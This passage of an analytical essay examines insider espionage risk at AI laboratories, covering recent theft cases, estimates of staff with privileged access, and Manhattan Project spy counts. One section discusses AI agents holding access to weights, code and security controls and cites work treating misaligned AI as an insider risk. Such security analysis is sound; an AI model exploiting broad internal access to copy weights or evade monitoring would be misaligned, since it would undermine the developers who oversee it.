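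Alfozan's Saudi contacts drew national attention to the case. Prosecutors say that he exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the royal family, who urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI project, writing, "Saudi needs you more than the US!" Alfozan agreed, but wanted to wait until his shares vested. He was also in touch with the Saudi communications minister, and repeatedly asked an OpenAI productivity tool about the company's meetings with the minister's department and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. After his arrest, a member of the Saudi military paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly out, according to a court filing cited in The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

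His lawyers say the government has no evidence he worked for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far. In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At a hearing on November 24, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse still released him on a $1 million bond that day. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

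Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only count against him, illegal interception of oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

Even if all the allegations are true, they have more than one possible explanation. A man about to join a Saudi AI project might want OpenAI's plans to impress his next employer, even if nobody had asked for them. The royal's messages make this slightly more likely than classic recruitment by an intelligence service, which would usually want a source inside OpenAI to stay there. But someone seeking only to advance his career had no obvious need to record a foreign government's meeting with the company.

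### Other cases

Four further cases concern AI research, AI chips or closely related work. The entries for Alfozan, the Ghandali case and xAI describe allegations.

| Case | Access | What the person took | Who was to benefit | How it came out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Documents on AI chips and data centers | 1,255 documents | His own start-up in China | A tip from outside | Convicted of theft; 12 months less a day; appeals pending |
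| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Offices and internal search tools | Recordings of dozens of meetings | Not established | Staff found a recorder in a meeting room | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in January 2027 |
| Samaneh Ghandali and two relatives, Google and other chip designers | Designs of processors for phones | Files on chip security, and photographs of screens | Not established; some material allegedly reached Iran | Google's monitoring flagged one of them | Indicted in February 2026 for theft and obstruction, not economic espionage |
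| Xuechen Li, xAI | Work on the Grok models | Confidential files about Grok | A new job at OpenAI | xAI's review of its logs | xAI sued in August 2025; a judge temporarily barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google's self-driving car project | Senior engineer | About 14,000 files, by the company's count | His start-up, which Uber bought | A supplier sent the company a drawing by mistake | Pleaded guilty to one count; 18 months; pardoned in 2021 |
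| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple's car project | Hardware engineer | Circuit-board plans and equipment | A new job at the Chinese carmaker XPeng | Apple looked into his activity when he resigned | Pleaded guilty in 2022 |

In four of the six cases, the people involved apparently wanted to help their own careers, and no court has found that a foreign state was behind any of the six. Theft for a new job or start-up is therefore much better documented at AI companies than theft on a government's orders.

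Stealing for a start-up is easier to detect than spying for an intelligence service, so the known cases don't establish that it is much more common. An engineer who steals for a start-up has to raise money, hire people and show a product, and the former employer may hear about any of these. Ding announced his plans in an auditorium. Levandowski's new company ordered parts from a supplier that also worked for his old one. Zhang had to resign, which led Apple to look at what he had been doing. An employee who reports to an intelligence service keeps the same job and says nothing, and the service also has good reason to keep quiet about what it receives.

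Prosecutors can prove that a state was involved if they have the right evidence, such as the watch and bank transfers in the Twitter case. Another jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. Xiaoqing Zheng* (2024). A conspiracy charge depends on what people agreed to do, which avoids some of the timing problems that defeated the counts against Ding. Without payments or messages, though, prosecutors have to infer a motive from an engineer's later career.

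States can also profit from thefts they never ordered. Nobody has shown that a Chinese official told Ding to take anything, but Shanghai's talent program gave him a reason to bring back what he knew, and he hoped to win state-owned companies as customers. On the present evidence, Ding doesn't belong in a count of spies, although Google's loss would have been the same if a handler had directed him.

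Each of the six cases also left behind a file, a photograph or a recorder as evidence. None involves someone who only described a training method in conversation. An employer's logs could miss that kind of disclosure entirely, so any list of court cases could miss it too.

### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. The 2026 prosecutions did not change this. Ding's files described hardware and the software that runs it, and OpenAI said after Alfozan's arrest that it had no sign that anyone had taken weights, source code or customer data.

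Weights have leaked in less serious ways. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had put a version of an older model online. Mistral had given early customers access to the model, so it had to trust their employees as well as its own.

The lack of confirmed thefts is somewhat more reassuring for weights than for insights, which are far easier to take unnoticed. But a government that had stolen a model could run it secretly on its own computers, so outsiders would probably not learn of the theft from the model's use.

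### Why a short list is weak evidence

A case becomes public only if somebody notices the theft, identifies the thief, and decides to tell the public or go to court. Companies often have reasons to keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but informed neither the public nor the FBI, and the New York Times broke the story more than a year later. A company that suspects an employee can also dismiss her quietly to avoid alarming its customers. Governments sometimes prefer to watch a suspected spy, or to drop a prosecution that would reveal how they found out.

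Spies can also go undetected for decades. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with interruptions, for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001. If a state recruited an equally careful source in November 2022, when ChatGPT's release set off the present race in AI, that person could still be spying in the 2040s.

The absence of proven cases rules out little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that states have run 20 sources inside AI laboratories, and that each independently had a 5 percent chance of becoming publicly known. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is about 36 percent (0.95^20). With 100 sources it falls below 1 percent, so on this assumption the public record would be good evidence against very large numbers. But if each source had only a 1 percent chance of exposure, there would be a 37 percent chance that all 100 stayed hidden. Both exposure rates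 are invented, because nobody has measured how often AI companies catch spies.

Some evidence does point toward smaller numbers. American investigators have searched hard for Chinese espionage for years and had every incentive to announce what they found. Top officials spoke publicly about Ding when prosecutors charged him, yet his was still the first AI case to end in a conviction for economic espionage, which the judge then overturned. The same eagerness has produced false alarms. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ended in 2022, prosecutors charged a series of academics of Chinese origin in the United States, and most of those cases failed. A list of accusations can therefore include people who were never spies and still miss the actual ones.

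## Who counts as having privileged access, and how many people have it?

Forecasters can't determine from court records how many sources states have inside AI laboratories, so they estimate how many people could leak something important and multiply that by the share they think are compromised. The first number can range from a few dozen to well over a thousand at the same company, depending on what "access" means.

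### The two-kilobyte line

Dean's AI 2027 security forecast gives the most precise definition of privileged access. Employees have it if the company authorizes them to see more than 10 percent of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. The threshold is therefore 2 kilobytes, or about 340 words.

Drawing up this list would mean gathering everything the laboratory had learned in the past month, ranking it by how much it would help a rival, and keeping the top 20 kilobytes, about seven pages of text. The list can include code as well as plain English, but model weights are far too large. Anything older than 30 days drops off, so an employee who qualifies in March may fall below the threshold in April without any change in her job. An employee counts if the company allows her to open the notes, even if she never has. The 10 percent threshold excludes people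 who know only one small thing.

Suppose a laboratory's top 20 kilobytes consist of eight notes, and four of its employees have permission to open some of them.

| Rank | Note | Size | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to clean and mix the training text | 3 KB | Pretraining researcher |
| 2 | How to score the model's answers | 2 KB | Safety researcher |
| 3 | A cheaper network layout | 2 KB | Pretraining researcher |
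| 4 | How to keep thousands of chips in step | 1.5 KB | Infrastructure engineer |
| 5 | Settings for reinforcement learning | 1.5 KB | None of the four |
| 6 | Experiments that failed | 4 KB | Pretraining researcher |
| 7 | Plan for the next training run | 3 KB | Executive's assistant |
| 8 | A faster way to run the finished model | 3 KB | None of the four |

The pretraining researcher, who works on the first stage of training, is allowed to open 9 kilobytes, or 45 percent of the list, and easily meets the definition, which requires more than 10 percent. The executive's assistant also meets it because she manages a mailbox containing the 3-kilobyte plan, though she may not understand the plan. The infrastructure engineer keeps the data center running but is allowed to read only 1.5 kilobytes, so he doesn't meet it. The safety researcher doesn't either, because her 2 kilobytes are exactly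 10 percent of the list, but she will if somebody adds her to the chat channel about the network layout.

Elsewhere in the forecast, including in the estimate of how many people have access in 2026, Dean uses a list of 10 kilobytes. The threshold is then 1 kilobyte, and the last three notes are no longer on the list. The pretraining researcher still counts as having access. The engineer and the safety researcher now do too, with 15 and 20 percent, but the assistant no longer does because the plan isn't on the shorter list. In a company of thousands, such changes may partly cancel out, but Dean treats the two lists as interchangeable without showing that the changes cancel out.

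### Administrators, model weights and badges

Corporate security teams use "privileged" in another sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards many companies follow, defines a privileged user as someone trusted to perform security functions that ordinary users may not, such as creating accounts or changing permissions. Most privileged users are system administrators. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) gives the example of Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco who shut the city out of parts of its fiber-optic network. He could do this without secret knowledge because his job gave him legitimate control of the network.

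Someone worried about model theft would count the people who can copy the weights, since many employees use a model every day without being able to take it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) therefore separates people who can only send a model requests, people who can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), and people who can access its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. It also calls for a separate count of people who can use versions with reduced safety filters, because an insider could do harm with such a version without stealing anything.

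US government rules on insider threats define insiders most broadly. Pistillo and colleagues summarize the definition as anyone with authorized access to an organization's information, buildings, equipment, networks, staff or other important resources. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a "special understanding" of the organization, which people keep after they leave. This definition covers even an AI company's receptionist, but the company has to follow such rules only for its classified government work.

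Suppose the laboratory in the example has 1,000 employees and 200 contractors, the infrastructure engineer administers its servers, and he and the two researchers can all copy the weights. The totals below are also invented, and illustrate only how much the count can vary with the definition.

| Definition | Which of the four count | People in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators with special powers | Infrastructure engineer | 40 |
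| Able to copy the weights | Infrastructure engineer, pretraining researcher, safety researcher | 150 |
| More than 2 KB of Dean's 20 KB list | Pretraining researcher, executive's assistant | 400 |
| Authorized access of any kind | All four | 1,200 |

The engineer and the safety researcher could each steal the whole model, but neither has privileged access by Dean's definition. That definition is reasonable if the concern is leaked methods, because a company has to watch different people for leaks than for theft of the weights. But it's a mistake to apply the rate of spies among one kind of insider to a headcount of another.

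### Where the forecast's numbers come from

Dean estimates that in 2024 about 1,000 people had privileged access at the leading American company and 200 at the leading Chinese one. In Dean's forecast, the American number rises to about 2,000 through 2026 and the Chinese number to about 1,000. The American number then falls to 200 in 2027 and to about 100 by the end of that year. Dean expects both numbers to stay below 100 after that.

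None of these figures comes from company records. Dean calls the figure of roughly 1,000 employees who worked with model weights in their daily research in December 2024 an assumption, and gives no source for the others. Dean also uses 1,000 for the number of employees with broad access to algorithmic insights and for the size of the leading company's team. These three groups would be the same size only if nearly everyone at the company were a researcher with wide access. That may be roughly true of a young start-up, but it can't be true of a company with large sales and finance departments.

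The numbers for 2027 depend on events in the scenario. In it, China steals an American model early in the year, the US government steps in to improve security, and AI systems take over so much of the research that the company can dismiss some researchers and cut the rest off from most of one another's work. Without those events, a laboratory would have much less reason to cut access tenfold in a year. Dean then multiplies the headcounts by an assumed rate of compromise, so doubling a headcount also doubles the estimated number of spies.

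### How many people work at the laboratories?

Anthropic has had to disclose its total workforce because it plans to sell shares to the public. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Dean's figure of 1,000 people working with weights in December 2024 therefore can't be for Anthropic alone. It could still be right for OpenAI, or for the two companies together.

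Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that about 56 percent of Anthropic's employees are technical, drawing on a study by the company's own research institute. The share was 61 percent a year earlier and fell because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If Anthropic has 5,300 employees, roughly 3,000 are technical at 56 percent. Many of them build products and don't need to know how the company trains its models, so probably far fewer than 3,000 would pass Dean's test. For 2,000 to be right, two-thirds of the technical staff would have to pass, which seems high but is possible at a company that shares its research widely.

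Anthropic tripled in size within a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, so at least two-thirds of its employees had been there for less than a year. Any estimate from before that growth is badly out of date.

OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which relies on two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Most of the new jobs were to be in product development, engineering, research and sales, but the article doesn't give a figure for each. Dean's 2,000 would be 44 percent of the March workforce and 25 percent of the planned one.

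The number of people with privileged access is harder to estimate at the other laboratories. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has about 190,000 employees but doesn't report how many work for Google DeepMind. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 contributors, but many of them worked on one component and would know little about the rest. In China, the political scientist Amy Zegart and her colleague Emerson Johnston found more than 200 authors on five papers from DeepSeek, then the country's best-known AI developer. That is close to Dean's figure of 200, although author lists leave out administrators and managers and can include people who have since left.

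No laboratory appears to have published how many people can copy its weights or read its most important research. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access to their models, and acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current practice. The reports would go to regulators confidentially, because details of the defenses could help a malicious insider, so the public wouldn't see the numbers even if every company complied. The proposed levels also cover access to models rather than methods, so a company could report accurately without knowing how many people could describe from memory how it prepares its training data.

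### Problems with ranking and permission

Nobody can reliably rank secrets by usefulness while they are new. A careful researcher in 2017 might have left reinforcement learning from human feedback off a list of the most useful ones. Two senior scientists who each wrote down their laboratory's most useful 20 kilobytes of secrets would probably produce different lists. A company could partly solve this problem by asking several scientists for lists and counting the employees who qualify as having privileged access under most of them, which would be accurate enough to distinguish 200 people from 2,000.

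Measuring secrets by length can also miss people who know short but valuable ideas. The 2022 correction, to use more text and a smaller model, fits in one sentence and would take up about half a percent of the list. An employee who knew only that sentence before its publication would have fallen far below the line, despite holding one of the most valuable secrets in the field. Dean's test works best when useful knowledge is spread over many notes.

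The 30-day window has a similar drawback. It suits training tricks that rivals soon rediscover, but Linwei Ding took chip and data center designs, which can stay useful for years. An engineer with access to every hardware design Google had ever made, but to nothing from the past month, would not count.

Permission is also an imperfect guide to what people know. Many employees never open some of the documents they are allowed to read, but this matters little for estimating what a spy could take, since a spy would open as many as seemed safe. Employees also learn things nobody has authorized them to know, which is a bigger problem. A colleague may explain a result over lunch, or leave a folder open to the whole company. The infrastructure engineer in the example has permission to read one note, but as an administrator he could probably open all eight. A list of permissions also would not have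 revealed the recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan is accused of hiding at OpenAI.

### People outside the headcount

Dean counts only employees, which leaves out office cleaners, but also suggests that a $5,000 bribe to a cleaner might be enough to steal important insights from a company with relaxed security. A cleaner can't search the company's files but can photograph a whiteboard or plant a device when nobody else is in the building.

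Contractors can have as much access as employees. Pistillo and colleagues use six American insiders to illustrate authorized access. Two of them, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, worked for contractors and had access to highly classified material. At an AI company, contractors may write training examples, rate a model's answers or test the model before release, and the instructions they receive can reveal what the company is trying to improve.

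Laboratories also depend on computers owned by other companies. Anthropic has large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX and several smaller suppliers, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Technicians at these companies may handle servers on which a model is running. Dean thinks the leading laboratories probably rely on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, so that whoever operates the machine can't read it. If it works as intended, technicians can handle the servers without having access to the weights.

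Encryption does less to hide a customer's plans, because a supplier has to know how many chips the customer will need and when. That is a clue to the size and date of the next big training run. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a report that Anthropic will spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, and notes that Google also owns Anthropic shares without ordinary voting rights. So employees of Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, have legitimate reasons to know something about Anthropic's plans. Other investors may also hear about those plans before they invest.

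Outside evaluators see more of the research itself. METR's staff saw the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's published assessment, so by Anthropic's own judgment, people outside the company know things that would be useful to a rival. Officials who received the confidential reports that Delaney and colleagues propose would learn how a laboratory guards against insiders, which would also be useful to a rival.

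Former employees probably matter most of all these groups, because they know as much the day after they leave as the day before. If 2,000 people at a laboratory have privileged access and 10 percent of them leave each year, about 17 leave each month, so at any time about 17 people outside the company have knowledge that is less than a month old. Adding them hardly changes the total of 2,000. But if the laboratory cuts the group to 100 by removing everyone else's access, the 1,900 people who lost it will know nearly as much as the remaining 100 for the first few weeks.

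### AI agents with access

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Financial Express reports that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in the research groups. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. The companies may measure agents' time differently, so these figures don't show which company is more automated. In September, Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint.

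To do this work, AI agents need permission to read code and run experiments. Delaney and colleagues note that a company's internal models often have access to its training systems, its private code, and sometimes the weights and security controls. An employee with the same permissions would be near the top of any list of people with privileged access. But most US insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so they may not cover AI models. The memo recommends that the government test and monitor models in sensitive roles much as it vets and monitors people.

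Adding AI agents to the headcount would make little sense. The number of running copies of one model may fall from thousands to a few hundred within a day. Every copy also shares the model's flaws, whereas employees don't all turn to spying at once. An intelligence service can't coerce an AI agent by threatening its family, but it can recruit the employee who gives the agent its instructions.

For this reason, agents change how many humans have privileged access more than they add to the count themselves. Reading time used to limit what an employee could take. Ding needed almost a year to copy 14,000 pages, which an agent with his permissions could probably have searched and summarized within a day. Agents can also explain material that an employee doesn't understand. The executive's assistant in the example can ask a model what the plan for the next training run means and which parts a competitor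 would want. According to prosecutors, Alfozan was already asking an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings.

Employees in non-technical jobs have adopted AI agents quickly. At Anthropic, their sessions with coding agents rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, according to Financial Express, and one sales representative built a working sales dashboard in three or four hours. This use is legitimate, but it affects how well companies' files are protected. Many companies have let staff open more files than they need, partly because few people would look at them or know what to do with them. That is a much weaker safeguard when everyone has an agent that can search the files and make use of them.

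Agents could also reduce the number of people who need access, which is how Dean expects the leading American company to get from 2,000 to 100. But at Anthropic, the number of technical employees has kept growing so far, even as junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires, NDTV reports. Even if the cut comes, each of the remaining 100 would direct far more agents than a researcher does today. Unless the company gave those agents narrow permissions, one compromised employee could take more than any of the 2,000 could have before.

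## How many spies were there in the Manhattan Project?

The rate of compromise that Dean applies to the headcounts starts at 0.5 percent. He calls this roughly consistent with the share of spies among the thousand most important employees of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. That rate would mean five spies, but Dean doesn't name them or give a source.

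Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs, while factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Universities such as Columbia and Chicago did research for the factories, and a British and Canadian team worked on reactors in Canada. No German or Japanese spy got into the project, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. The known spies all worked for the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Some reported to the civilian intelligence service, later called the KGB, and others to the GRU, which was military intelligence.

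### Nine names

Historians have named seven people who spied inside the American project and two who spied, or probably did, in Canada.

| Name | Job | What the Soviets received | Strength of the evidence | Publicly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist at Los Alamos; earlier a consultant on an Oak Ridge plant | Detailed bomb designs; methods of enriching uranium | He confessed | 1950 |
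| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Data on the bomb's design | Decrypted cables, KGB files and a guarded admission | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Information on the explosives; part of a trigger | He confessed | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | Unknown | Strong but indirect | 2019 |
| George Koval | Army technician at Oak Ridge and in Dayton, Ohio | Mostly information on plutonium and on the bomb's polonium initiator | Russia honored him as its agent | 2007 |
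| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist at Columbia and Chicago | Uncertain, perhaps thousands of pages | Strong, though he always denied it | 1948 |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer at Kellex, which designed an Oak Ridge plant | Plant designs | KGB files | 2009 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada who visited Chicago | Reactor research; a tiny sample of uranium-235 | He confessed | 1946 |
| Bruno Pontecorvo | Italian physicist in Canada | Reactor research, according to OSTI | He fled to the Soviet Union but denied spying | 1950 |

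Much of the evidence comes from cables that Soviet intelligence officers sent between 1940 and 1948. American codebreakers read some of them in a project code-named Venona, and the US government released the results in 1995. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied extracts from the agency's archive into notebooks that became public in 2009.

The case against Seborer shows how historians can identify a spy who never confessed. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced it together from a few dozen pages in FBI files. In 1955 a lawyer named Isidore Needleman told Jack Childs, a fellow communist and FBI informant, that Seborer had given the Soviets the formula for the atomic bomb. Needleman wrote the names of Seborer and his relatives on paper, which he then burned. A KGB message in Vassiliev's notebooks separately mentions a source called GODSEND, one of three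 brothers in a spy ring, who had worked at Los Alamos and was thought to be at university in 1947. Seborer matches every detail, and by 1955 he was living in East Germany under the name Smith. But according to the same message, the ring "had hardly been used for work". Seborer was almost certainly a Soviet source, but he may not have supplied much.

The case against Hiskey is nearly as strong. Klehr and Haynes (2023), in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, report that Army investigators saw him meet Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living in New York under a false identity. In 1944 the investigators searched Hiskey's luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes that outlined the whole project. In a 1948 message, the KGB complained that a source called "Kemp" had been completely exposed, and Hiskey was the only atomic spy who fitted that description. Russian accounts credit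 Kemp with nearly 4,000 pages of documents. Some of these may have come from somebody else, because Adams was visiting Chicago regularly before Hiskey moved there.

OSTI lists four sources that it could identify only by code name: FOGEL, QUANTUM, ERIC and MAR. Historians who used Vassiliev's notebooks have since named three of them. FOGEL was Russell McNutt, so a list that includes both names counts him twice. The historians identified QUANTUM as Boris Podolsky, a physics professor in Cincinnati, and ERIC as Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist in Cambridge, England. Neither is known to have worked at one of the project's American sites. MAR, a physicist who moved to Hanford in October 1943, is still unidentified, as is a stranger who left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York in the summer of 1944. Soviet officers wanted to recruit the stranger but never found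 out who he was.

Several famous names don't belong in the count. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the US executed in 1953, never worked for the project. Julius passed on what Ethel's brother, Greenglass, told him. John Cairncross and Donald Maclean, who probably gave Moscow its first news of a possible bomb in 1941, were British officials. Others lost their jobs on weaker evidence. Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, had met Soviet officials, but Klehr and Haynes find no evidence that he gave them large amounts of information. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist there, was excluded before he learned any secrets.

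### Dividing by the workforce

The project was so large that the proportion of spies depends almost entirely on who counts as an employee. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates the total from an internal personnel report. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. But turnover was high, with about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers needing to be replaced every month, so the project hired far more people than it ever employed at once. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires off a graph that runs to the end of 1946, and estimates 485,000 up to August 1945. Anyone hired twice would appear twice in these totals.

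Los Alamos barely shows on the same graph, with a couple of thousand people at most. The graph covers contractors' staff, however, and so appears to leave out soldiers. That is a serious gap for this purpose, because Greenglass, Seborer and Koval were all soldiers and Fuchs belonged to a British delegation. About 1,800 soldiers with technical training worked at Los Alamos by August 1945, which brings its staff to roughly 3,800. (The town's population was over 6,000 by the end of the war, according to PBS, but that includes families.)

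It is harder to say how many scientists had broad knowledge of the project. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* explains that only officials and top scientists knew what was being built, but it doesn't give a number. The last row of the table assumes 500.

| Group | People | Known spies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hired by the end of 1946 | 610,000 | 7 | 0.001% |
| Everyone hired by August 1945 | 485,000 | 7 | 0.0014% |
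| Workforce at its peak | 125,310 | 7 | 0.006% |
| Los Alamos staff, with soldiers | 3,800 | 4 | 0.11% |
| Los Alamos staff, without soldiers | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Scientists with broad knowledge | 500 (assumed) | 2 (Fuchs and Hall) | 0.4% |

The highest rate of spies in the Manhattan Project is about 350 times the lowest. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what AI developers can learn from these spies, correctly says they made up less than 0.1 percent of employees, but the rate for everyone hired during the war is about 70 times lower than that. The lowest rates don't help estimate how many spies an AI laboratory might have. Most of the people included in them poured concrete or ran machines whose purpose they didn't know, so the Soviets had little reason to recruit them.

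The fifth row overstates the rate because it leaves out the soldiers but still counts two of them, Greenglass and Seborer, as spies. The fourth row gives the best estimate for Los Alamos, about one known spy in 950 people.

The rate also changed over time. In June 1944, when the workforce peaked, none of the four Los Alamos spies was spying there. Fuchs and Greenglass had not yet arrived, Hall first contacted the Soviets that autumn, and Seborer started on December 21. All four were then at the laboratory until after the war ended, so the rate of 0.11 percent describes 1945. By 1947 all four had left, and the rate had fallen to zero, as far as anyone knows. The KGB urged Greenglass to study at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, and offered to pay, but the university turned him down.

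### Which five?

Dean may have been thinking of Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Seborer and Koval, the five spies whom recent histories most often place inside the American project. Five in a thousand is 0.5 percent, but only Fuchs was certainly among the project's thousand most important employees.

In *Oscar Seborer*, the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2020) compares the spies' positions. Fuchs wrote reports with Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, and knew at least something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. The laboratory classed Greenglass, a machinist, as only "semi-skilled", but classed 15 other soldiers in his group as skilled. Seborer worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. The director of the first bomb test called him "extremely valuable", but Seborer was a technician who wrote no reports and almost certainly wasn't on the scientific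 staff. Koval, who monitored radiation, doesn't rank any higher.

Hall is a borderline case for a list of the project's thousand most important people. He was a physicist working on the central problem of the bomb's design, but he was 19 and had just left Harvard. He might well be left out, because the list would also have to include the engineers and managers who built the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

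Greenglass and Seborer have a better claim to be counted among the thousand if membership depends on access, as it does in Dean's definition of privileged access. Greenglass handled parts whose shape was a valuable secret, but so did the other machinists in his group, and hundreds of technicians elsewhere at Los Alamos had access to secrets of similar value. Counting Greenglass therefore means counting all of them, which would expand the group to several thousand people. If it had 4,000 members, including all seven of the American project's known spies, the rate would be less than 0.2 percent.

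Selecting by scientific importance gives these results for a group of 1,000:

| Who counts | At any time in the war | In early 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Scientists at American sites | 0.3% (Fuchs, Hall, Hiskey) | 0.2% (Fuchs, Hall) |
| Scientists at American and Canadian sites | 0.5% (adding Nunn May and Pontecorvo) | 0.4% (without Hiskey) |
| All nine names, whatever their jobs | 0.9% | Up to 0.8% |

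The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because Dean's rate is the share of employees who are leaking at a given moment. The Army had removed Hiskey from the project before Hall offered to spy, so the two never spied at the same time.

The number of scientists who spied reaches five only if we include Canada, accept the disputed case of Pontecorvo and count over the whole war. Adding MAR would make six. The bottom row isn't a real estimate, because it counts two soldiers from the workshops while its total of a thousand leaves out nearly all their colleagues.

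The known cases support a rate of 0.1 to 0.3 percent better than 0.5 percent, but the difference is only two to four people, so a few undiscovered spies would make Dean right. The choice of a thousand is also arbitrary, since three scientists would be 0.6 percent of the top 500 and 0.15 percent of the top 2,000. Dean's figure is a rough estimate of the right order of magnitude.

### A count that took 75 years

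The project's security officers thought they had stopped the spies. According to their internal history, written in 1944, prompt action had in each case prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). One of their agents worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects, and others posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers.

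The official history, quoted in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. It also records more than 1,000 general investigations of "subversive" activity.

None of these figures is a count of spies. Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The 100 espionage cases were suspicions, and a suspect could be innocent or appear in more than one case. The project's most damaging spies weren't detected until after the war. If each case had been a different, real spy, the rate among everyone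 hired during the war would be about 14 times the one in the table, and the list could still have missed Fuchs.

The number of publicly named spies inside the American project rose very slowly, from none in 1947 to one in 1948, when Hiskey refused to answer questions from a congressional committee. The arrests of Fuchs and Greenglass raised it to three in 1950. According to the Nuclear Museum, Fuchs recognized a photograph of his courier, Harry Gold, who then gave up Greenglass. The count stayed at three until 1995, when the release of the Venona cables exposed Hall. Koval became the fifth in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous medal. McNutt became the sixth in 2009 and Seborer the seventh in 2019, four years after his death in Moscow.

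In January 2009, the history pages of Los Alamos National Laboratory listed three known spies and a possible fourth called Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet intelligence invented Perseus to draw attention away from Hall, who was still alive. The actual fourth spy was Seborer. Gibson (2025) reports in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* that the laboratory now lists Seborer and the other three.

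American investigators knew about some of the spies long before the public did. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s and questioned him, but he admitted nothing, and the government didn't want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables. He was never charged, and made a partial admission only in 1997, according to the Nuclear Museum. The FBI knew about Seborer from 1955 but limited its investigation to protect Childs, who was reporting on the leaders of the American Communist Party. Much of the evidence against Hiskey came from illegal searches. Russia also kept quiet, because its intelligence services don't name sources who never confessed.

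But even the FBI's private count was years behind. It didn't hear about Seborer's spying until nearly a decade after he left Los Alamos. Seven is a minimum, and the release of more files could raise it again.

### Fences, badges and open safes

For most workers, security was strict. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without permission from General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, a practice called compartmentalization. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) explains that the Army chose the remote site of Los Alamos partly to keep secrets from spreading through scientists' social and professional contacts. Guards checked passes at the gates day and night.

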